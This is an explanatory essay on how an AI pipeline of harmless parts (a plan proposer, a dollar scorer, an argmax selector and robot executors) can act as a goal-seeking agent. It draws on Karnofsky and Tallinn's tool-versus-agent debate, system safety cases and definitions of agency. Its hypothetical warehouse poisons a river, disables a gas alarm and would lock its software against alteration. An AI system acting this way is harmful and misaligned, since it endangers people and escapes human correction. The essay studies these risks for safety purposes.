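# Dangerous AI Systems Built from Harmless Parts: Separate Planning, Scoring and Acting Components

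## The thought experiment and the terms it needs

Software firms often build large AI systems out of smaller ones. A program that writes plans may come from one company and a program that forecasts their results from another, with a page or two of ordinary code passing the output of the first to the second. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, have long worried that a system built this way might do great damage even though nobody put a harmful goal into any of its parts. The thought experiment below describes the simplest case, with four parts that a business might sensibly want to buy and a single number, measured in dollars.

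### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a firm that runs a cold-storage warehouse buys four products from four suppliers. The first is a proposer, a program that lists possible actions. The second is a scorer, which predicts how many dollars each action would earn. The third is a selector, which picks the action with the highest prediction. The fourth is an executor, a fleet of robots with a login to the firm's bank account, which carries out any written plan it receives. The firm joins the four in that order to form the pipeline. No supplier knows what the firm will connect its product to.

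On Monday morning the firm's computer sends the proposer a description of the business, including its stock, contracts and cash, what the robots can lift and where they can go. The proposer returns four thousand plans, each a paragraph of text, in no particular order. (All the figures here are invented.) Plan 212 is to lease out an empty bay. Plan 1,650 is to raise prices for the customers who would find it hardest to move their goods elsewhere. Plan 3,071 is to drain the old coolant into the river at night, which saves the fee of the contractor who normally removes it.

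The scorer receives these plans one at a time, along with the description of the business. For each plan, it returns the number of dollars it predicts the firm would have gained after a year of carrying it out. It gives the empty bay 41,000, the price rise 63,000 and the coolant plan 118,000. The coolant figure already subtracts the likely fine, weighted by the chance that an inspector finds out. Suppose the forecast is accurate. Harm to the people who drink from the river lowers the figure only to the extent that it would cost the firm money.

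The selector receives four thousand numbers and never the text of a plan. It returns "3,071". The computer looks up plan 3,071 and sends it to the robots, which open the valves.

Each supplier could inspect its own product afterwards and find it working as sold. The scorer would have been good accounting software in a firm where a manager reads the forecasts before anyone acts on them.

### Scaffolding, argmax, tools, oracles and agents

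The code that sent the description, collected the numbers and looked up plan 3,071 is scaffolding, meaning ordinary code that calls AI models, passes outputs between them and connects them to tools or machines. It contains no AI, and a competent student could write it in an afternoon.

The selector performs an operation that mathematicians write as argmax. The maximum of a list of scores is the highest score, here 118,000. The argmax is the option that has that score, here plan 3,071. If $A$ is the set of plans from the proposer, $D$ the data about the business and $M$ the money gained after a year, the choice $a^*$ of the whole pipeline is

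$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}[M \mid a, D]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[M \mid a, D]$ is the expected gain if the robots carry out plan $a$: the average over the possible results, each weighted by its probability. The proposer supplies $A$, the scorer estimates the expectation and the selector takes the argmax. The executor does not appear in the formula at all, which is one reason why people can look at the mathematics of such a system and see only a calculation.

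Whether a calculation like this one counts as dangerous depends a good deal on what happens to its result. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made that the basis of a distinction between tool AI and agent AI. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes his definitions, and both have two steps. The first step is identical: calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given a set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a user, with the likely intermediate results and the runners-up. An agent's second step is "Execute Action A". Stuart Armstrong illustrates the difference in *Tools versus agents* with an AI that receives the request to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, killing everybody and curing all diseases. The agent might go ahead with the first. The tool prints both, and people choose the second. (How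 much protection that human step really gives is a matter for "From advice to action, and who joins the parts".)

"Tool AI" also has another meaning. In January 2022 the blog Astral Codex Ten used it for systems that do one specific thing very well, such as a chess engine that cannot drive a car. That sense limits what a system knows, whereas in Karnofsky's sense a tool AI can have broad knowledge but only reports information or suggestions and leaves action to people. Karnofsky's sense is the one that matters for the pipeline, because a scorer has to know about inspectors, fines and coolant to score plan 3,071 correctly.

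An oracle is a system that answers questions. The scorer is a limited oracle, since it answers the same question about dollars repeatedly. Tools and oracles overlap, and writers disagree about where to draw the line. A commenter on Armstrong's post distinguished them by motive. On this view, an oracle has a lasting aim of giving good answers, which might lead it to interfere with the world to improve them, while a tool works out the reply to one request without any aim that extends to later requests.

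Definitions of "agent" vary widely. *Agents* (Willison, 2025) gives two. The older one, from the computer scientist Peter Norvig, covers anything that can perceive its environment and act upon it, including a thermostat. The newer one, from the engineer Chip Huyen, covers systems based on large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text, like those behind chatbots) that plan an approach and then run tools in a loop until they achieve a goal. The pipeline nearly fits Huyen's definition, but its goal of "as many dollars as possible" has no end point. Here, an agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions because of the results it predicts for them, a definition stricter than Norvig's and looser than Huyen's. The four components together meet this definition, but a thermostat doesn't, because it predicts nothing. The scorer alone doesn't meet it either, because it predicts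 results but doesn't choose actions. Nor do the robots, which may plan their own footsteps but don't choose the job.

### Karnofsky's seven lines

The pipeline has a close precedent in a piece of pseudocode, a program sketched for human readers. In May 2011 Karnofsky was arguing by email with the programmer Jaan Tallinn about the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every kind of intellectual work. Karnofsky thought an AGI could work like Google Maps, which scores routes and shows the best one without driving the car. In the emails, which they agreed to publish (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), he sketched such a "Google Maps AGI" in seven lines. The dollar signs in the code mark variables.

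- `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input());` The program reads the user's request and turns it into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how well it meets the request. Karnofsky assumed that this step would grasp what a speaker wants about as well as a person does.
- `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions {` It then takes the possible actions one at a time, from a list that Karnofsky treated as fixed.
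- `$action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data);` For each action it forecasts what would happen, using more data than any human could digest. Karnofsky considered this the one function that would have to go beyond the abilities of existing people and computers.
- `$utility = utility_function($action_outcome);` The utility function turns the forecast into a number.
- `if ($utility > $leading_utility) { $leading_utility = $utility; $leading_action = $action; }` If the number beats the best so far, the program remembers it and the action it belongs to. At the end of the list the remembered action is the argmax.
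- `report($leading_action);` The program displays the winner to the user, split into steps, with predictions for different times and assumptions.

Here is the warehouse in the same form:

```
best_dollars, best_plan = 0, do_nothing
for plan in proposer(business):
    dollars = scorer(plan, business)
    if dollars > best_dollars:
        best_dollars, best_plan = dollars, plan
executor(best_plan)
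```

The loop is Karnofsky's, with the proposer replacing his ready-made list. The scorer combines his prediction and utility lines, and the selector performs his comparison. The last line turns the adviser into the pipeline by replacing `report` with `executor`.

There is a second change, and it would be misleading to hide it. Karnofsky's program tries to work out what the user means. A warehouse manager who typed "make us more money" presumably would not mean "and poison the river if it pays", and a program with a human grasp of the request would mark plan 3,071 down. The pipeline skips that step and counts dollars, a proxy: a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. So swapping the last line gives a pipeline in general, and fixing the utility function at dollars gives this one. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, had objections to the code itself,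 among them that no program could look at all possible actions; they belong to "Whether capable parts can stay free of goals".)

Karnofsky thought it was good news that the swap was so small. In the definitions that Gwern quotes, he points out that programmers can choose the tool version of the second step wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and that most or all modern software allows this. But programmers can also use the same separation to make the opposite choice. Astral Codex Ten quotes a remark, credited to Yudkowsky, that a system that only plans for hypothetical cases is "one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous kind.

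Tallinn had made much the same point before Karnofsky wrote his seven lines. On 13 May 2011 he asked Karnofsky to imagine a powerful oracle that only answers questions, and a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal that somebody connects to it. His example was a program that keeps asking the oracle which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce atmospheric oxygen as far as possible. This setup doesn't require an intelligent master program or an oracle that wants to harm anyone. Later that month he asked whether adding such a loop to the Google Maps AGI would be trivial. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely". His reservation was that a program that can only send packets might accomplish less than an able-bodied human with plenty of money.

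The thought experiment removes that doubt by assuming a warehouse with robots and a bank login. The version with dollars and robot bodies is best treated as an unattributed illustration, closely related to Tallinn's master program.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* considers language models that plan and forecast without being agents. A weak goal-seeking system could query them and become much more effective at achieving its goal. One component in that scenario already has a goal, whereas none in the warehouse does, though the column of dollar figures could arguably count as one. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* also separates a planner from a plan executor, but as a possible route to safety. Each service works for about an hour before handing over, so neither optimises over the long term, whereas the warehouse's scorer looks a year ahead. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts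 two directions in current engineering, one towards bounded planning and forecasting services that stay inside human control loops and the other towards integrated agents that take over more of the control. The warehouse pipeline mixes the two, since it is built from bounded services but has no human control loop.

### The argument in five premises

A polluted river is bad, but firms run entirely by people have polluted rivers too. The full argument is about catastrophe.

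1. Suppliers can build and test each part without giving it a harmful goal.
2. Once joined, the parts choose actions for their predicted dollars.
3. Over a wide enough range of options, the action worth the most dollars does catastrophic harm.
4. The executor carries out the choice without an effective check.
5. Parts accurate enough for all this can exist without goals of their own.

If all five hold, a system made entirely of benign components, meaning parts with no harmful goals of their own, can do catastrophic harm.

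The first premise, which is about intentions and testing, is easy to confuse with the fifth, which is about ability. A simple planning program that lists ways to fill a warehouse satisfies the first. But a proposer that could produce a plan to corner the world's grain supply, and a scorer that could evaluate it correctly, would have to be extraordinarily capable, and perhaps nothing becomes that capable without acquiring aims. When Karnofsky asked which function in his code was the worrying one, Tallinn named `prediction_function`, and he later complained that it hid all the potential problems. Karnofsky could not see why, since people estimate the consequences of an action without performing it and a computer could do the same.

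The result also depends on which premise is false. If the third is false, the pipeline is no worse than a greedy business. If the fourth is false, a competent person reads the winning plan and can refuse it, so the firm has only a tool AI. If the fifth is false, the danger may well remain, but it would come from a part that had goals, so the example would no longer support the argument about harmless parts.

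The conclusion is only that such a system is possible. One coherent example is enough to refute the inference "every part is safe, so the whole is safe", but it doesn't show how likely anybody is to build such a system. In their 2011 emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn largely agreed that a master program could turn an adviser into something that acts, but they disagreed widely about what to expect. In June Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's position as at least 99% confidence that three things would all be true: the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create an AGI of another kind. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his view but close enough for their purposes. Tallinn gave the combination a probability of less than 10%, and probably less than 1% once he had weighed further evidence. Karnofsky's confidence rested in large part on his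 guess that people do not connect software to something that acts until they are very sure it is safe.

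## What makes a component benign

The first premise is that suppliers can build and test each part without giving it a harmful goal. This seems almost too easy to accept in the warehouse example, where every supplier could find nothing wrong with its own product. But "nothing wrong" can mean several different things, and people who argue about harmless parts often shift from one meaning to another.

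### Benign in aim, alone and in company

A component can be benign in three senses. It is benign in aim if it has no harmful goal of its own, benign alone if its outputs do no harm before anyone or anything uses them, and benign in company if it never contributes to harm, whatever system it joins.

A component can have some of these properties without having all of them. A chess program that aimed to kill people but could only print chess moves on a screen would be benign alone but not benign in aim. A kitchen timer is benign in aim and benign alone, but someone can use it to set off a bomb.

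The argument's premise is only that the parts are benign in aim, because its conclusion is only about parts without harmful goals. If the premise were that the parts are benign in company, the argument would contradict itself, since such parts could never contribute to a harmful system. The inference it is meant to refute, that a system is safe if all its parts are benign, would then be trivially true. Someone who reasons "each part passed its safety tests, so the product is safe" has usually shown that the parts are benign in aim or benign alone, but the conclusion follows only if they are benign in company.

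Three of the pipeline's four parts are more or less benign alone. They output a list of plans, a column of figures and the number of the winning plan, which harm nobody while they stay in a computer's memory. The fourth part, the executor, moves valves and money. Any system that does physical harm must have at least one part that acts on the physical world, so the executor is benign alone only in the weak sense that it hurts nobody on its supplier's test bench, with its supplier's plans.

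Almost nobody could establish that a useful component is benign in combination with others. A program that prints the same blank line whatever its input probably is, but it has no use. Researchers have shown that people can misuse AI models in combination even when each model is safe by itself, so testing components separately isn't enough. A catalogue of 1,000 products, any of which can fill any of the four places in a pipeline, allows a trillion pipelines. Testing one per second would take about 32,000 years, and the catalogue would change in that time. A proof can sometimes replace testing, but it requires a description of the other components, and customers may connect any product, including ones that don't exist yet.

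### A lethal plan, its price and one line of code

Suppose the proposer's list also includes plan 2,207, which is to disconnect the gas alarm because it keeps interrupting work, and let the night shift carry on without it. The plan will probably kill somebody. Is a proposer that lists such a plan still benign?

The proposer can be benign in aim. The supplier sold a program that lists a wide range of possible plans, and any list of four thousand things a warehouse could do will include some awful ones. A safety officer might buy the same program to find out which shortcuts would tempt the management. But if lethal plans turned up far more often than breadth could explain, or if the proposer worded them in ways that won high scores, the supplier would have reason to suspect that it was steering toward them. Whether the proposer is benign on its own depends on the plan. Working instructions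 for a nerve agent are harmful merely to hand over, whereas "disconnect the alarm" teaches nobody anything. The warehouse case shows that the proposer is not always benign when combined with other components.

The scorer receives plan 2,207 and returns 96,000, having subtracted the expected compensation and the expected fine. The number is repellent, but it may well be accurate. A scorer that secretly returned low figures for lethal plans would make the warehouse safer, but it would also be distorting its forecasts to influence what happened next, which is closer to having a goal than anything the accurate scorer does. The goal would be a good one, but a supplier who wanted a part with no goals would have failed to build it. The supplier could instead disclose that the program subtracts ten million for each expected death. That might be a sensible product, but its output would no longer be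 a forecast of dollars.

As for the selector, here is all of it:

```
best_plan = max(plans, key=dollars)
```

The selector is too simple to contain an aim. The same operation finds the longest river in an atlas. An inspector can know its output for every possible input and still learn nothing about whether the warehouse will poison anyone. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make systems safe by examining their parts more thoroughly, because the selector has nothing more to examine.

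### Why engineers treat safety as a property of systems

Engineers met this problem long before anyone proposed giving a language model access to a bank account. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) begins by distinguishing reliability from safety, two words that people tend to use interchangeably. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are events that involve an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A chemical plant can manufacture its product very reliably while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood. Operators who ignore the prescribed procedure are unreliable, but some have prevented accidents by doing so.

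A component fails when it doesn't do what its makers required of it. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes haven't failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Leveson therefore distinguishes component failure accidents, in which something breaks, from component interaction accidents, which result from how the parts affect one another. In an interaction accident every part may meet its requirements, so making the parts more reliable would not prevent it.

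Her first example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that was due to land on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The software had to shut down the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The legs unfolded much earlier, at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. In ground tests, the jolt of unfolding usually produced a false touchdown signal lasting about 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as a landing, so any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to count.

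The designers had included a check for faulty sensors. At 40 metres, where the software was first allowed to shut down the engines, it ignored any sensor that was already reporting contact. By then the jolt was long over and the sensors were reading correctly, so they passed. But the software had stored the earlier "landing" and had not cleared it, so all the conditions for shutdown were met. With its engines off, the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. One extra line of code to reset the stored value would have prevented this, and engineers added it to the software for the next lander.

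This explanation is only probable. The lander sent no data during its descent, and JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the laboratory that managed the mission, does not rule out other causes, although the board had "little doubt" about this one. Sources also disagree about whether every part met its specification, because they rely on different documents. Leveson writes that the legs and the software both performed as their requirements specified, whereas the JPL board writes that the software "was not properly implemented". The requirements for the whole system forbade any use of the sensor data until the last 12 metres of the descent (later changed to 40), but engineers omitted this rule from the separate software specification, which the programmers satisfied. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that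 neither the software specification nor the test plans required anyone to verify immunity to such transient signals.

So the lander is a clear case of an interaction accident only if the software should be judged against its own specification. That is the relevant standard for the warehouse, since a supplier works to the specification it has and often never sees the customer's. The board also reported that, before the landing, a team of more than fifty senior engineers had drawn up a tree of the ways the mission could fail, which included a premature touchdown signal. After the contractor described the software's design and testing to them, they had no concerns.

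The components can also be people. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew had lowered the bow with ballast because the loading ramp could not reach the upper deck. The first officer had returned to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, as officers commonly did, and the captain could not see the doors from there. Leveson argues that the designers, schedulers and managers each made reasonable decisions given what they knew. The case is a less clear example than the lander because one component did not work as specified: the crewman responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his cabin. It still supports her point that one lapse was not enough to cause the accident, since a sister ship had crossed from Dover with its doors open a few years earlier and arrived safely.

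The chemical plant resembles the warehouse more closely than the lander or the ferry does, because those two failed in their missions while the warehouse succeeds in its own. Leveson distinguishes a system's mission from its constraints, which limit the acceptable ways of achieving the mission. Earning dollars is a mission, while keeping coolant out of the river is a constraint that none of the four products' specifications includes. *System safety engineering* (2014), a short account of her method, explains that an analysis starts with a list of such constraints for the whole system. For the plant at Bhopal in India, where a leak of methyl isocyanate killed some 2,000 people on conservative estimates, one constraint was that this chemical must never touch water.

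### Two pricing rules and a book about flies

The lander case involved at least one document with a missing sentence. A smaller case from 2011 required no such omission, and its arithmetic can be checked by hand. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a member of his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, and found two new copies on Amazon for more than a million dollars each. Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) lists the prices as $1,730,045.91 from a seller called profnath and $2,198,177.95 from one called bordeebook.

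Eisen watched the prices change and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, profnath's software set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook's software set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

Profnath's rule makes its copy the cheapest by a small margin, 9.98 dollars against 10. Such rules were ordinary. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report that sellers could use software to stay, for example, a dollar below their rivals. Bordeebook's rule looks stranger because it keeps its copy the more expensive of the two. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and would have to buy a copy elsewhere if an order came in, so its price had to cover that purchase and leave a profit. Some buyers would pay the extra because bordeebook had an excellent customer rating.

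Against a rival whose price stays put, either rule settles in one step. If bordeebook had stayed at 134.97 dollars, profnath would have moved to 134.74 and remained there. If profnath had stayed at 106.23, bordeebook would have moved to 134.97 and remained there. Against each other they never settle. Write $b_n$ for bordeebook's price after $n$ rounds, where each seller reprices once per round:

$$b_{n+1} = 1.270589 \times 0.9983 \times b_n \approx 1.2684 \, b_n$$

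The price rises by about 26.8 per cent a round and doubles roughly every three rounds. Two rounds from $2,198,177.95 give about $3,536,675, within a dollar of the price Eisen saw at the end of the next day. Eight more rounds give the $23.7 million in the title, the peak on 18 April. On the 19th profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. From there, the same rules would have taken about 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, to return to the peak.

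Prices grow exponentially whenever the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17 per cent is enough. If bordeebook had also undercut profnath, both prices would have fallen towards zero. So nobody could have predicted from either program alone whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same. The case does not model the whole pipeline, since neither program forecast anything or compared plans, and it did little harm. But two pricing rules, neither designed to cause harm, together produced a price that neither seller could have wanted.

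### When safety does carry over

Computer scientists can prove that a system built from parts is safe by using a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part has a stated guarantee that holds as long as its surroundings meet a stated assumption. Whoever joins the parts then checks that every assumption follows from the guarantees of the other parts or from known facts about the surroundings.

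Suppose the two booksellers wanted to be certain that neither price would ever exceed 200 dollars. Profnath's rule guarantees this for its own price if bordeebook's last price was at most 200, since 0.9983 times 200 is 199.66. Bordeebook's rule doesn't guarantee the same for its price, even if profnath's last price was at most 200, since 1.270589 times 200 is 254.12. If bordeebook's program also had a ceiling of 200, two prices that started at 200 or less would always stay there.

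Promises that depend on each other do not always make a system safe. If each seller promises only to stay below 200 when the other does, both can be far above 200 without breaking their promises. The proof avoids this problem because each promise is about the next price and assumes something only about the previous one. If both prices start below 200, they therefore stay below 200 at every step.

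The lander fits the same description. Its software assumed that two positive readings in a row meant ground. Nobody had guaranteed that, and tests of the legs had shown it to be false. For the warehouse, the promises might read like this:

| Part | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Every plan is one the robots could carry out | The description of the business is accurate, and somebody will weed out unacceptable plans |
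| Scorer | The figure is an accurate forecast of dollars gained after a year | The plan describes what the robots will really do, and the reader will weigh other things besides the figure |
| Selector | The plan returned has the highest figure | The user wants the highest figure |
| Executor | The robots carry out the plan as written | Somebody has judged the plan acceptable |

The pipeline breaks the last assumption in the table. By the time a plan reaches the robots, the other parts have guaranteed that it is feasible, that its forecast is accurate and that no other plan on the list has a higher score, but not that anyone has judged it acceptable. The proposer and the scorer were built for a customer who would judge the plans afterwards, and the robots for a customer who had already done so. In an ordinary firm a manager does this, as all three suppliers assumed, though probably none of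 their manuals mentions it. Without the manager, every component still works, and the robots can carry out a plan that nobody has judged.

Writing the assumption down would help, though it would not be enough. A program can check whether a price is below 200 dollars far more easily than whether a plan is acceptable, and some part or person has to be able to give that guarantee before the reasoning can start. (Who is legally responsible when nobody gives it is a question for "From advice to action, and who joins the parts".)

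### Is a scorer that ignores harm already faulty?

A critic might answer that the scorer is defective, so the example is not built only from harmless parts. The scorer forecast the results of poisoning a river but output only 118,000, omitting the poisoning, which any decent person would mention first. On this view, a better scorer would have avoided the whole problem.

The firm asked how many dollars the plan would earn, and the scorer's figure was correct. Some users need exactly that figure. For example, an official who wants to set the fine for dumping coolant high enough that no firm can profit from it needs to know what a firm gains by dumping. A scorer that marked the plan down because of the harm would understate the gain, and the official would set the fine too low. Because the same program is dangerous in the warehouse and useful to the official, it is hard to locate the defect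 in the program itself.

The objection keeps some force all the same. Leveson allows that a part's requirements may themselves include behaviour that is undesirable in the larger system. A supplier who knew that customers were connecting its scorer directly to robots could hardly hide behind the specification, and "predict dollars" is arguably a bad requirement for that use. But a bad requirement is not a harmful goal, and the first premise only denies that the parts have harmful goals. (It also takes the forecast to be accurate. What errors in the scorer do is a matter for "Why the action worth most dollars can be catastrophic".)

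This defence makes the premise easy to satisfy, since even brakes and kitchen timers meet it. Anyone can confirm that the selector meets it by reading one line of code. A scorer built from a large trained model is harder to check, because its supplier can test its outputs but cannot read the program and see that it contains no goal. So for very capable parts, the first premise depends on the fifth, which is about ability.

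Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) divide AI risks into four kinds in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, and the warehouse is hard to place among them. In misuse, a user intends the harm, but the firm did not. In a mistake, the AI system does not know that it will cause harm, but the warehouse's scorer had enough information about the coolant to estimate the fine. Structural risks arise among several people, organisations or systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm. In the warehouse, a single change would have prevented it, such as robots that refuse to open the valves. That leaves misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a very broad sense, and the label fits if the four products count as one AI system.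 However, the information about the river is in the scorer, while the selector makes the choice and the robots open the valves.

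## Where the goal lies when no part has one

The argument's second premise is that the four products, once joined, choose actions for their predicted dollars. A sceptic might object to the word "for". A selector that returns the largest of four thousand numbers probably has no more interest in money than running water has in reaching the sea. If nothing inside the warehouse wants dollars, it is odd to say that the warehouse does.

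The premise requires only that the system have a goal, not that anything in it wants something. A system goal is the outcome towards which the joined parts steer, whether or not any one part represents it as a goal. "Steer" is vague, and people have tried to make it precise in different ways. Some look for the goal that best predicts what the system does. Others ask what the system would do if its actions had different effects, or look inside the system for a stored goal. These methods nearly always agree on the goal of a person with a shopping list, but not on the goal of the warehouse.

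### Prediction, adaptation and representation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, an idea he called the intentional stance. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises it as the view that a system is an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as an attempt to optimise some objective. A competitor who has never heard of proposers or scorers can assume that the warehouse's goal is to make money, and so predict that it will stop paying the coolant contractor as soon as dumping costs less. On this view the warehouse has a goal even though none of its parts has one.

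The stance can be applied to anything, since everything behaves as if it wanted to do what it does. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) also judge a group by whether treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour. They point out that anything can be described as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Such a description is never wrong, but it doesn't help predict behaviour. They therefore count something as a non-trivial agent only if the way it acts differs between at least two settings.

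Kenton and colleagues propose a causal definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that exactly fits a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

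Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way to the one it chose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. If instead the ice becomes so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four, it should also choose left, in order to end up on the right. A mouse that adapts in both cases is evidently after the cheese and has no fixed preference for stepping right.

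The same experiment works on the warehouse. Plan 3,071, draining the coolant into the river, scored 118,000 dollars. Suppose the runner-up is plan 2,207, disconnecting the gas alarm, at 96,000. If the city raises the fine for dumping enough to lower the forecast for plan 3,071 by more than 22,000 dollars, the selector switches to plan 2,207. So the warehouse meets the causal definition.

None of the four products meets it alone. The selector returns the largest number regardless of the consequences, and the robots carry out whatever text they receive. The scorer's figure does change when the fine changes, but only because the outcome it forecasts has changed. It would return the same figure even if the firm had no plans to use it.

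Actor–critic algorithms, a common type of learning program, have a similar structure. They learn by trial and error, and their designers want them to earn as much of some reward as possible. The actor picks actions to maximise the critic's prediction of the reward, and the critic is trained only to make those predictions accurate. Neither part maximises the reward itself, but the pair seems to. Kenton and colleagues suggested redrawing the pair as a single agent that pursues reward. Jørgensen and colleagues later proved, for a single decision, that the one-agent picture predicts the same results as the two-part picture within the range of changes the proof covers. In the warehouse, the scorer does roughly the critic's job, and the proposer and selector together do the actor's.

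Looking for a stored goal gives a different result. Karnofsky's seven lines contain a variable called `utility_function`, and an inspector could point to it. The warehouse code has nothing like that. The scorer has a detailed model of money, but it only forecasts money, as a weather service forecasts rain. The selector maximises a variable called `dollars`, but the robots would still open the valves if a programmer renamed it `x`. The goal "as many dollars as possible" may not appear in any file. If the whole arrangement counts as representing the goal, then anything that steers towards a target represents that target, and looking inside the system adds nothing to watching what it does.

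A system can also store a goal without pursuing it. To forecast the results of a price rise, the scorer probably has to represent what the competitor across the road is trying to achieve, but that doesn't make the warehouse pursue her goal.

### Counting trees instead of dollars

We can see what sets the system goal by replacing one part and leaving the others unchanged. Suppose the firm replaces the dollar scorer with a forestry charity's forecasting program, which predicts, for each plan, how many trees the firm will have planted after a year. The proposer sends the same four thousand plans. The selector is the same line of code, and its variable is still named `dollars`, although it now holds a number of trees.

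Plan 3,071 now scores 0, and the river stays clean. Planting the grass verge scores 140. Plan 2,655 wins with 88,000 by selling the frozen goods that customers have left in the warehouse and spending the money on saplings. (These figures are also invented.) The dollar scorer had put this plan far below zero because the firm would lose its customers and the lawsuits that followed. The tree scorer counts these losses only where they would leave less money for saplings, so the robots start loading the customers' fish onto lorries.

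In the formula for the pipeline's choice, trees have replaced money and nothing else has changed. A warehouse that pursued dollars now pursues trees, and just as single-mindedly. The test also works on the other parts:

| Replacement | What the warehouse now steers towards |
|---|---|
| Tree scorer for dollar scorer | Trees planted |
| Another proposer with an equally broad list | Dollars, perhaps by a different plan |
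| `min` for `max` in the selector | The greatest possible loss |
| A random choice for `max` in the selector | Nothing in particular |
| Another make of robot with the same abilities | Dollars |
| A printer for the robots | Nothing, until somebody acts on the printout |

The dollar scorer in the first row helps determine the system's goal, but it does not have that goal itself. With `min` in the selector, the same scorer gives a warehouse that throws money away, and with a printer as the executor, it gives a report. The scorer determines what the system counts, the selector determines whether more of it is better, and the executor turns the result into action.

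The test can mislead if the proposer's list is too short. A proposer that only ever lists three ways of stacking boxes would leave the dollar scorer and the tree scorer with much the same choice, and the warehouse would look as if it had no goal beyond tidy shelves. The goal shows only when the options are varied enough for the two scorers to disagree. (Why a search over many options might end in seizing money and control, whatever the scorer counts, is the subject of the power-seeking theorems in "Why the action worth most dollars can be catastrophic".)

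### A robot that shoots at blue things

Some machines appear to have goals but don't. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Yvain, describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It rolls forward, sweeps its camera across the scene and fires at any area where the blue in the image passes a threshold. Anyone who watched it would conclude that its goal is to eliminate blue objects.

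Yvain describes a robot that shoots at whatever its camera sees as blue. When a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, which has no effect, and it does the same on its next visit. If somebody covers its camera with a lens that turns yellow into blue, it shoots at yellow things and doesn't try to remove the lens. Yvain then adds a human-level intelligence to the robot as a side module and teaches the module how projectors work. The robot still fires at the hologram, because the intelligence isn't connected to the trigger. Yvain calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If anyone had the goal of removing blue, it was the people who built the robot, perhaps to fight an enemy in blue uniforms.

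A commenter on the essay gave the reason in terms close to the causal definition: the robot's decisions do not depend on how the future depends on those decisions. The warehouse differs because it chooses plans by their predicted results. Its closest equivalent to the hologram would be a customer who signs large contracts and never pays. An accurate scorer would predict that the money won't arrive, so the selector would not choose the plan to serve him. The warehouse also doesn't need a special line of code about lenses. If the proposer listed "lock the cabinet so that nobody can alter the software" and the scorer predicted a profit from it, the warehouse's robots would fit the lock.

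Another commenter, Wei Dai, described a variant that complicates any account that relies on stored goals. His robot contains an explicit model of the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, and a utility function that gives blue cells a negative value. The model always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when the laser hits it. This robot behaves exactly like the original and wastes its shots on the same hologram, but it contains a stored goal, defined in terms of a grid that doesn't exist.

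The people who built the robot would presumably rewrite its program if someone told them about holograms. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar result with a thermostat. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent by their definition. The thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Likewise, when a program learns by trial and error, its policy will generally not adapt once training stops and the policy is frozen, so they treat the training process and the policy together as the agent.

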